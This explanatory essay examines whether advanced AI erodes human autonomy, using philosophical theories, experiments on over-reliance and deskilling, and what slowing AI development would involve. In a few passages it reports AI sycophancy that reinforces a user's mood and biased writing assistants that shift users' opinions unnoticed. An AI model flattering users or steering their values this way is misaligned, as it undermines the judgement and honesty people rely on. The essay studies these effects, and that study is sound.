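# Human autonomy and advanced AI: effects on judgement and decision-making, and whether they are a reason to slow development

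## What autonomy is, and what the pace of AI development means

Human autonomy is people's capacity to judge, decide and act for themselves. As chatbots (programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language) have moved into everyday use, researchers in AI safety and AI governance have begun to ask whether advanced AI weakens that capacity. Whether such a loss would be a reason to develop AI more slowly is a separate question. AI could erode people's judgement without slower development being the right response, and people have reasons for wanting slower development that have nothing to do with autonomy.

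Standard inventories of AI risk already include the loss of human autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence that drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats it as one of two "systemic" risks, alongside effects on the labour market. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and has a category for the loss of human agency and autonomy. This category covers people handing key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that reduce people's control over their lives. A neighbouring category covers over-reliance. Inclusion in these inventories shows that people have raised a risk, but is little evidence of how likely it is. The number of people exposed is easier to establish. Bengio and colleagues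 report that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries this was over half the population, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America it was probably under a tenth.

### A decision about a job

Suppose an accountant who has worked at one firm for nine years gets an offer from a smaller company. The new job pays less, but the work is more interesting and the town is nearer her parents. She describes her situation to an AI assistant and asks whether to leave. The assistant recommends leaving, and she hands in her notice.

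In the definition that Bengio and colleagues adopt, autonomy is the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions accordingly. It has two parts. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and do not result from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which here means understanding, planning and self-regulation. Researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure autonomy in people's dealings with AI, so this is a working definition, but it helps separate the ways the accountant's decision could go wrong.

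Authenticity fails if the conversation produced the wish. Suppose she wrote to the assistant after a bad week and described her manager harshly because of it. AI systems often show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic answer would reinforce her mood and give her reasons for it, and by the evening she might believe that she had wanted to leave for years. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the definition leaves open whether such unintended influence is manipulation.

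Her agency can fail even when her judgement is sound. Suppose she decides, for good reasons of her own, to join the smaller company, but its screening software picks up a false entry in her record and the company withdraws the offer. Bengio and colleagues include cases like this because AI can degrade the information institutions hold about people as well as the information people receive.

A failure of competence takes longer to become apparent. For some years the accountant has let the assistant read contracts and pension statements for her, and she can no longer tell that its summary of her notice period is wrong. She therefore cannot endorse her reasons with real understanding or carry out the plan properly.

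Psychologists working in Self-Determination Theory, a theory of human motivation, add that autonomy includes a sense of ownership over one's actions. That sense alone is a poor guide to autonomy, since the accountant in the sycophancy version of the story feels that the decision is entirely hers.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Philosophers have devoted much of their effort to authenticity, or what makes a desire one's own. The most influential account is Harry Frankfurt's. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as leave the firm, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. The accountant may want her wish to leave to move her to act, or she may regard it as mere restlessness and want to be rid of it. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to lead to action a second-order volition, and on his account a person acts freely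 when she identifies wholeheartedly with the desire she acts on. He was writing about freedom of the will, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that others later adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

On an account of this kind, autonomy depends only on whether a person's motives fit her own standpoint, not on where that standpoint came from or how well informed it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the awkward consequence that an addict who would rather resist an irresistible craving fails to govern himself, while an addict who has the same craving and doesn't object to it counts as autonomous.

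The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lays out two standard objections to the idea that autonomy requires identifying with one's desires. First, if "identifying" with a desire means only acknowledging it as part of oneself, people can identify with an addiction or with something others have imposed on them. If it means approving of the desire, the condition is too strict, because people do not fully approve of many of their authentic traits. Second, whatever shaped a person's first-order desires may also have shaped her second-order judgements about them. If those judgements need checking at a third level, the third level needs checking at a fourth, and the regress continues.

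With AI assistants, the regress is a practical problem. The accountant suspects that her wish to leave came from her conversation with the assistant, but she asks the same assistant whether the wish is really hers, so she is relying on it to check its own influence on her.

Defenders of the approach answer that the reflection must itself be free of distorting factors, or must have the right kind of history. Gerald Dworkin, who had held a view close to Frankfurt's, stopped requiring identification altogether. He still required the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires, along with "some ability both to alter one's preferences and to make them effective" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). On this view, autonomy is a capacity that a person can have without using it on a given day. The view also gives a usable test for the accountant,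 which is whether she could still have changed her mind and acted on the change.

Rival "reasons-responsive" accounts hold that people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a sufficiently wide range of the reasons there actually are. Suppose the smaller company is close to bankruptcy. If the accountant would go ahead with her plan even after learning this, because the assistant's recommendation has settled the matter for her, then on these accounts she is not governing herself, however strongly she endorses the plan.

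### Options and other people

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, held that autonomy depends partly on conditions outside a person's mind. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, summarise the conditions he sets in *The Morality of Freedom* as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. They use the second condition to argue for conserving the environment, because damage to the natural world can reduce people's options. Their argument applies even if nobody has been deceived or made less intelligent. By the same reasoning, if firms stopped employing accountants, our accountant would lose autonomy even if no AI system had influenced her beliefs.

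Feminist philosophers developed theories of relational autonomy. Many of them had distrusted the older ideal of autonomy because it seemed to praise the self-sufficient man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sorts these theories partly by the role they give to other people. In causal versions, relationships with parents, teachers and friends build up the capacity for autonomy, and oppressive relationships stunt it. In constitutive versions, social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a slave lacks it whatever he thinks or wants. In both versions, depending on others is not a defect in itself. If asking a friend about a job is compatible with autonomy, asking an AI assistant cannot be ruled out just because it means relying on advice.

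*Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie’s relational theory of autonomy* presents Mackenzie's detailed account, in which seven conditions fall along three axes and any assessment of a person's autonomy has to take account of context. Self-determination is, roughly, having the freedom and opportunities to make choices that matter. Self-governance is having the skills and self-knowledge to choose in line with one's values. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to choose. This last axis captures a loss that the other accounts tend to miss. An accountant with good options and sound judgement may, after years of checking everything with an AI assistant, stop trusting any conclusion she has reached alone.

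### The person who submits willingly

Philosophers test these accounts on the Deferential Wife, a character invented by Thomas Hill. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his career. She does not defer on some matters so that he will defer on others. She is content, but she tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

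Andrea Westlund observes that the wife seems to pass Frankfurt's test, since she shows no ambivalence about her role. Gerald Dworkin accepted such results and held that an autonomous person could even choose to live as a slave. On his later view, it also matters whether she could still revise the preference. On Raz's conditions, the verdict depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether she had other lives open to her and whether her husband coerces or manipulates her. She does badly on Mackenzie's third axis because she places little value on her own ends. Marina Oshana's account is harsher still, because it defines autonomy as actual power and authority over the choices that direct one's life. On this account, a person who has given up that power lacks autonomy, however gladly she gave it up.

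The wife's upbringing may explain her contentment, but it is hard to say why that would disqualify it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a similar woman, raised to believe that women should be subordinate, who judges on reflection that her life is a good one. She seems to lack the ability to reflect critically on the values behind that judgement, but requiring that ability would restart the regress.

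The alternative is to define autonomy so that it excludes servility, as "strong substantive" theories do. But this definition favours some ways of life over others, and may be used to justify outsiders overriding adults' informed choices. Uma Narayan studied women in a secluded Sufi community in India who acknowledged that veiling and seclusion limited their education and mobility, but also named benefits they valued. She objects to describing such women as dupes, and would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion.

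Suppose the accountant relies on an AI assistant instead of her husband. She lets it choose her job, then her town, then which friends to keep up with, and she is happy with the results. Nothing is wrong with this on a pure endorsement view, but on Oshana's view she has lost much of her autonomy. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not mention such a case, but it requires an *effective* ability to set goals and act on them, which endorsement alone does not supply. On the most natural reading, which is close to Dworkin's later position, her contented reliance is compatible with autonomy only as long as she could still question the arrangement and live without it.

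### Freedom, welfare and the length of a life

Having more choices is not the same as having more autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, freedom generally concerns the ability to act without constraint, and on some views with adequate resources, whereas autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. An assistant that finds the accountant twenty job vacancies gives her more freedom, but if its ranking also determines what she wants, she has less autonomy. The definition that Bengio and colleagues use blurs this distinction, because its "agency" part includes much of what these philosophers would call freedom. A finding that AI has reduced autonomy in this broad sense may therefore mean that people have fewer opportunities, even though their values are still their own.

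Autonomy is also distinct from welfare. The assistant may be right, and the accountant may flourish in the new town even though she barely made the decision herself. John Stuart Mill thought self-government was one ingredient of well-being, so in his view she would still have lost something. Others ask why the capacity for self-government should have value apart from what people achieve with it.

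Engineers also use "autonomy" to describe machines acting without supervision. As machine autonomy increases, human autonomy can decrease, stay the same or increase. An assistant that sends job applications unsupervised may give the accountant time to think about what she wants, or it may commit her to interviews she never chose.

Autonomy can also be local, about a single trait or choice, or global, about the person's whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with addicted smokers, who may be unable to quit but still govern everything else they do. Delegation, the handing of a task or decision to an AI system, often gives up some local autonomy for more global autonomy. The accountant who lets the assistant compare pension schemes loses a little control over that choice but gains time for the decisions she cares about. She has also used her own judgement, since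 an agent who follows advice still has to decide to follow it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy stresses. But sensible local decisions may not add up to a self-directed life. She could have a good reason to defer each time and still find after ten years that she has set none of the goals she is living by.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. Philosophers distinguish a basic level, which most adults meet and which entitles them to have others respect their decisions, from an ideal that few if any people reach. Most of the losses AI might cause would leave people between the two. The accountant can become a worse judge of her own affairs and still be entitled to have others respect her decisions.

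### What can be slowed

Developers train AI systems and release them, and people and organisations adopt them. Each of these parts of AI development has its own speed. In discussing effects on jobs, Bengio and colleagues treat the speed of capability gains and the speed of adoption as separate unknowns, because costs, organisational friction and the work of fitting new systems to old ones can slow adoption even while capabilities advance quickly.

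Arguments about the pace of AI usually concern frontier development, the training of systems more capable than any that exist, and slowing means deliberately reducing the pace of that work. Developers now get a growing share of their gains from refining a model after its initial training and from using more computing power when it generates an answer. They could still make progress in both ways if the size of initial training runs were capped.

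A company can slow the release of a model without slowing development. It can offer the model to a small group first, or only through an online service that it controls. The public then gets access later, while the company can go on training the model's successor. Adoption can also slow without any action by developers, as when a school keeps assistants out of its classrooms. Bengio and colleagues list pacing deployment, so that workers have time to adapt, among the proposed remedies for labour-market disruption.

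Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, affects how quickly the pace of AI development changes. Bengio and colleagues give it as an example of how progress before 2030 could accelerate dramatically, while shortages of data or energy could make progress slow down or level off. A limit on automated AI research would target the acceleration, and human researchers could carry on as before.

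These differences matter to the accountant because her assistant already exists. If every developer stopped training models tomorrow, it would still answer her questions as it does today. Slower adoption would have affected her directly, but slower frontier development could protect her only indirectly, by delaying more capable successors or by giving employers, schools and lawmakers time to deal with present systems.

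"Slowing" also covers policies of very different strength. In a hypothetical case, the computing power used in the largest training run is 1 unit today and doubles every six months.

| Policy | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowing | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Slower growth (doubling every 12 months) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One-year pause, then the old rate | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Ban on larger runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

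Slower growth and the pause reach the same point after two years. Under the pause, there are no larger runs for one year, then development resumes at its old speed and every later step arrives a year late. Slower growth never stops development, but it leaves more time between steps for as long as the policy lasts. A ban has no end date, so it goes beyond slowing in the sense used here. But a pause that ends only when developers meet some safety condition becomes a ban in practice if they never meet it.

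Bans can also apply to things other than training. Bengio and colleagues describe "red lines", boundaries that rule out particular capabilities, impacts or types of use, and note that these are hard to agree on and enforce. A red line against a type of use, such as letting an assistant make hiring decisions on its own, could protect the accountant without slowing frontier development.

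## When following AI advice is a loss of autonomy

People who follow advice can still govern themselves, as the accountant does when she consults a pension adviser before signing. Whether she still does so when she follows an AI assistant depends largely on how she comes to follow it. Suppose it tells her that her notice period is three months. If it has read such clauses correctly before, and she would check again if an answer seemed odd, her deference is justified. If the contract in front of her says one month and she still goes by the assistant, she has over-relied on it, because the advice was wrong and she could have found that out. If she has stopped asking herself whether its answers are right, she has surrendered her judgement, even if it makes no mistakes.

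Researchers can measure over-reliance by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Surrender of judgement is harder to observe, because someone who checks a correct answer before accepting it gives the same response as someone who accepts it without thinking.

### Raz's test for authority

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) sets out when a person may reasonably let someone else's decision replace her own. The account, which he revised in a later essay, mainly concerns governments and law, but it also fits experts. Raz argues that people should not weigh a legitimate authority's instruction alongside the reasons behind it, because the instruction already takes those reasons into account. If a doctor prescribes a low dose because of a patient's age, and the patient halves it for the same reason, she has counted her age twice.

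Raz sets two main conditions for legitimate authority. First, the person must be likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her, including those that come from her own goals, by following the authority than by trying to work things out for herself. This comparison covers a run of decisions, so an authority that sometimes errs can still qualify. Second, the matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, which Raz calls the independence condition.

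An AI adviser could meet both conditions on some subjects, since neither requires the adviser to be human. If an assistant reads contracts better than the accountant does, she has reason to defer to it about contracts, but that is no reason to defer to it about her friends. She also needs some way of knowing where it is reliable. A published accuracy score helps only a little, because it is an average over many questions and hers may be unusual.

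Satellite navigation is an easy case. A driver crossing an unfamiliar city reaches her hotel sooner by following the device than by reading a map, and few people value choosing between ring roads themselves. She is justified in following the device until she can see that it is directing her into a flooded street.

A patient can be justified in deferring to her doctor on one part of a decision but not on another. If she has an infection, she does better to take the antibiotic her doctor prescribes than to pick one herself. But suppose an operation would probably lengthen her life and damage her hearing. The doctor knows the odds, but most people would think it more important that she make the choice herself than that she make the best one. The same would be true of an AI system with a doctor's diagnostic skill.

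Suppose the accountant misses her brother's wedding and asks her assistant to write an apology, which she sends unread. The apology fails the independence condition because an apology is supposed to express the sender's own recognition of what she did, and she has not thought about it. This is true even if it is kinder and better worded than anything she would have written, and even if it makes her brother more likely to forgive her. If she had used the draft to work out what she regretted, then rewritten it, the apology would have been hers.

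The hardest case is an adviser that is always right. Nobody can over-rely on it, because it never gives wrong advice, and the accountant would always serve her goals better by following it. If only results mattered, she should follow it in everything. The independence condition gives her a reason to decide some things herself, at least her career and whom to marry, but only if deciding them herself has value apart from the result. People who care only about results will deny this, and Raz's test cannot prove them wrong. Such an adviser may also not be possible. Which job is right for the accountant depends partly on what she decides to care about, and until she has decided, there may be no right answer for the adviser to give.

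### How to count reliance

The usual measure is the over-reliance rate, which is the share of the wrong advice a person receives that she follows. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of someone who agrees with the AI 80% of the time when it is incorrect, so her over-reliance is 80%. The under-reliance rate is the share of the right advice she receives that she rejects.

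Suppose a person judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers. She gets 75 right on her own, and the AI gets 90 right. If she follows the AI every time, she gets 90 right, 15 more than she would alone. But she also follows all ten pieces of wrong advice, so her over-reliance rate is 100%.

| What she does | Wrong advice she agrees with (of 10) | Right advice she goes against (of 90) | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Right answers (of 100) |
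|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI every time | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| Checks well | 5 | 3 | 50% | 3% | 92 |
| Checks badly | 5 | 18 | 50% | 20% | 77 |
| Decides alone | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25% | 25% | 75 |

With an over-reliance rate *o* and an under-reliance rate *u*, the number of right answers is 90(1 − *u*) + 10(1 − *o*). Good and bad checkers can have the same over-reliance rate, here 50%, and get very different results. Checking beats following every time only if she rejects more wrong advice than right advice, and the AI gives nine times as much right advice as wrong. If the AI were right in 99 cases, perfect checking would give her only one more right answer. So as AI systems improve, a person who cares only about accuracy has less reason to keep using her own judgement.

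The bottom row, which assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, shows a flaw in the measure. She never looked at the AI's answers, but a researcher who counted how often she agreed with its wrong answers would still give her a rate of 25%, because she makes some of the same mistakes on her own. An experiment needs a comparison group that works without the AI to measure how much the AI contributed.

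### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount information that contradicts it. But psychologists have also found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often avoid using it afterwards, even when it does better than humans overall.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied both kinds of error with 2,784 online workers. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Next to each table was a figure "according to the AI", which the participant had to accept or reject. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the rest. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four of them with wrong figures. The researchers also varied whether people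 who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus.

A bad start did not make participants noticeably more suspicious, and the bonus did not make them more accurate. When rejecting a figure meant extra work, they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not suffer (68%, against 66% for those with no extra work). Attitudes to AI made more difference. Among the participants who had filled in a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the reason may simply be that sceptics are more careful people.

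Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. The over-reliance rate was therefore highest, at 69%, where participants were least able to find out that the figure was wrong. This suggests ignorance more than misplaced trust. Every participant saw suggestions, so there is no way to tell how many of these mistakes they would have made without them.

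Researchers can avoid the problem of ignorance by planting errors that anyone can see. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a task in which people list unusual uses for a paperclip, with help from an assistant that offers ten plausible suggestions and ten impossible ones. The measure of over-reliance is the number of impossible uses in a participant's final list. But participants could copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty, so copying many impossible ones might show carelessness more than belief in the suggestions.

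*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, included a comparison group that saw no AI suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, this group made fewer mistakes than every group that saw the suggestions, so the wrong advice did cause mistakes. Expertise gave some protection. When participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and online workers on about 76%.

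### Cognitive surrender

Over-reliance rates show little about how people think when they accept an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose that people often adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. Psychologists commonly divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain, which can assist or replace the other two.

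Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. Those with access consulted it on more than half of the trials. Compared with people working alone, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them.

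Shaw and Nave treat this rise and fall in accuracy as the behavioural signature of surrender, but justified deference would produce the same pattern. Participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the chatbot, and people who sensibly trust a good source will also make mistakes when it is wrong. Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same size, consulting the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, the point at which the expected gains and losses balance.

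Other findings fit surrender better. Anyone can check the bat-and-ball answer in a few seconds by adding the two prices. In the third experiment, participants earned money for each right answer and received feedback on each item, so they had a motive to check and signs that the chatbot was unreliable. The chatbot's faulty answers still lowered their accuracy. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

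The experiments thus give fairly good evidence that some people stop checking when checking is easy, but much weaker evidence about thinking in general. According to a summary for managers by Wharton Executive Education (2026), the two researchers argue that System 3 is as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Puzzles solved with a chatbot at hand cannot establish that, because they have short, definite answers, unlike the accountant's question about her job.

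### Advice about people's own lives

The most direct evidence on questions like hers comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The trial recruited 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, to talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers varied whether the model had a safety-oriented prompt, was told to give concrete advice, and had personal information about the participant. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to answer questions about what they had done.

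Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but the information came from only a few questionnaires, and commercial assistants may remember months of conversation. The share who followed advice stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

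These results do not give a rate of over-reliance, because nobody knows how much of the advice was wrong. Some of it must have been unwise for the person who received it, but a review found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter had removed those before participants saw them. Following high-stakes advice as often as low-stakes advice is a mistake only if the high-stakes advice is worse, or if people should demand more evidence before acting on it. The trial also had no human advisers, so it does not show that people follow an AI's advice more readily than they follow a friend's. Participants reported their own behaviour, which they may have misremembered or described in the way they thought the researchers wanted.

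The results for well-being matter more for Raz's test. People who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than the control group, but there was no difference by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvement than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. If deference is justified only where people do better by deferring, the trial gives little support for deferring to GPT-4o about one's life. Such deference could still be justified, since a well-being questionnaire two weeks later cannot show whether someone was right to leave her job.

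An experiment with money at stake gives reason to be cautious about the high self-reported figures. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants had a chance of winning £97 in a lottery and decided beforehand how much of it would go to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to that of human advisers, but neither changed the average donation. However, the AI was not instructed to favour larger or smaller donations, so its advice could have raised some donations and lowered others.

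### "Autocomplete for life"

These experiments mostly concern single decisions. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) considers what happens when AI guides nearly all of a person's decisions. He uses "agency" for the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and "autonomy" for self-rule, in which one's priorities originate in oneself. Autonomy in this sense is closer to what the previous section called authenticity.

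He argues that people face a dilemma. Modern life presents them with more choices than they can handle, and AI will add to them. If they refuse AI's help, they will become less effective than competitors who accept it, and may lose faith in their ability to act at all. If they accept it, they will increasingly choose from options that a system has selected and framed, so their priorities will become less their own. He calls the result "autocomplete for life".

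In a lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Koralus explains why people would keep delegating more to AI. They gain more from it when they use it for higher-level judgements. Giving it a general goal often works better than supervising each step, and it seems foolish not to let it suggest alternatives. The accountant might first ask it to compare two salaries, then ask which firms to consider, and finally ask what she should want from a career.

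Koralus compares this with "nudges", which steer people through the way choices are presented, for instance by enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudging, argues that general objections are pointless because every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that many choices come out the same under different but equivalent frames, and that a frame nobody designed differs from one built to produce a result. He also notes that some researchers find no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This weakens the case for nudging, but it also makes his own fear less certain, because for it to come true AI systems would have to frame choices far more effectively, or far more often, than a pension form does.

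Koralus also says in the lecture that being influenced is not in itself a loss of autonomy. In a good philosophical conversation, another person's questions can change someone's view, and the new view is still her own. Koralus asks at what point an apparent judgement stops being a person's own, but doesn't identify that point.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives a more exact diagnosis for people using AI within an area of skill, such as medicine or finance. It identifies two features of AI advice that undermine autonomy. One is a lack of reliable signs of failure. A radiologist operating an MRI scanner can see that a patient has stopped holding his breath, so she knows the image will be poor and pauses the scan. An AI system usually gives no such sign when a case is unlike anything in its training data, and it can be wrong while reporting high confidence. Users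 therefore cannot tell when to rely on it and when to think for themselves, so they rely on it too much or too little. This failure of competence can happen even to people who are trying hard to use their judgement. Reliance may also weaken the skill they need to notice errors.

The other feature is that AI advice can shift people's values without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with a biased writing assistant and tended to adopt its slant. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it went against it. But participants who did not notice the bias might still have been able to. People also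 absorb values from parents and colleagues in much the same way, so a condition strict enough to rule out the assistant's influence may also rule out much of an ordinary upbringing.

Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses of autonomy do no harm. A programmer who can no longer write code without help may have lost nothing important if she produces better programs with AI than she once did alone. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions or losing control over their values.

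### The reply that people have always relied on experts

People trusted doctors, lawyers and maps long before AI, and most could not have checked the advice they received. They have also worried about earlier aids to thought. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, concede that writing, printing and calculators never caused the collapse people feared, but argue that AI differs in three ways: it can replace judgement, whereas a calculator replaces only arithmetic; companies often design it to keep people using it; and a personalised system builds up a model of its user while she practises the task less.

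These differences distinguish AI from books and calculators more clearly than from human experts. A lawyer also exercises judgement on a client's behalf, a broker on commission gains from more trades, and a family doctor gets to know her patients over decades. Margondai and colleagues also acknowledge that some AI systems do not retain information about their users. The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that deference is in itself a loss of autonomy.

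It does less to answer Buijsman and colleagues. Patients cannot check a diagnosis, but they can check for a licence, seek a second opinion and sue for negligence, and the doctor knows this. These safeguards partly make up for patients' inability to spot errors themselves. A user can ask a second AI system, but it may share the first one's errors, and she usually has no professional body to complain to. Experts also tend to advise on one subject. A client who trusts her lawyer about contracts still has to make up her own mind about her friends, whereas an AI assistant will advise her on both.

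The reply also depends on experts using their own judgement. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system used in the United States to predict whether patients who request opioids may be addicted. It counts all of a person's recorded purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences. A doctor who knows that the painkillers were for a pet may still follow the system without trusting it, because disagreeing could end her career. Her patient believes he is relying on her judgement, but she has good reason not to use it.

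## Loss of skill and persistence

A doctor who follows a prediction system against her better judgement can still fall back on that judgement at first, but she may lose it after ten years of relying on the system. Similarly, an accountant who lets an AI assistant read contracts for years may lose the ability to spot a mistake in its summaries.

Handing over the reading is a form of cognitive offloading, which is mostly harmless for shopping lists and calculations. But it could lead to deskilling, most simply because the accountant gets less practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises research showing that pilots in automated cockpits get worse at skills they rarely use, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. As the accountant's reading gets worse, she also gets worse at catching the assistant's errors, so she has less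 warning that she needs the practice. And once an assistant can summarise a contract in ten seconds, spending an hour on one may feel unreasonable, so she may give up on contracts she could still understand with some effort.

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never acquiring it. The accountant read contracts for years before she had an AI assistant, so she may remember what careful reading involved. A trainee who has had one since his first day may never learn to read contracts, and he has no earlier standard to compare himself with. Experience may also affect what people learn from AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones.

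### Testing people after the AI is removed

How well someone works with an AI shows little about her own skill. If the accountant interprets 90 out of 100 clauses correctly with her assistant, the assistant may have done all the work. Testing her without it shows more, but the result is easy to misread. If she then gets 60 right, the drop of 30 measures the assistant's contribution. It doesn't show that she has lost skill, because she may have scored 60 before she ever used an assistant.

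Researchers therefore need a comparison group, and their choice of group affects what they can conclude. Suppose two groups of trainees start by getting 50 clauses right. One group practises alone for a month and reaches 70. The other practises with an AI assistant and reaches 60 when tested without it. The second group has learned less than the first, but it has not lost any skill. To show a loss, researchers also have to measure people's ability before and after they use the AI. Trattner, who writes about people checking factual claims, says the test should use new material and come after a delay, because an effect that appears within minutes may not last.

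### Fractions and reading passages

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 online participants in the United States and kept 1,058 in the analysis. In each experiment, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

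| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate after removal (AI group v control) | Skip rate after removal (AI group v control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: fractions | 305 | 0.57 v 0.74 | 0.20 v 0.11 |
| Second: fractions | 585 | 0.71 v 0.77 | 0.10 v 0.07 |
| Third: reading | 168 | 0.76 v 0.89 | 0.08 v 0.01 |

The first experiment found the largest gap in solve rates, but its rule for excluding participants was seriously flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, in order to leave out people who could not do fractions. But people in the AI group could get those answers from the AI, so many who could not do fractions probably stayed in. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group.

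By a rough calculation, the AI group would have lost about 44 more people if the rule had removed the same share of both groups. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 would have averaged about 0.75, level with the control group. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions alone could explain the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them. The control group also had a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. The researchers excluded similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skip rates was not significant. If AI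 had no effect on skipping, a gap at least that large would still occur in about 24 of every 100 such experiments. This experiment, the largest and best controlled of the three, is evidence of a modest fall in performance, but it does not settle whether people became less persistent.

The average result may not reflect differences in how people used the AI. When Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it, 61% said mainly to get answers, 27% said for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who got hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%.

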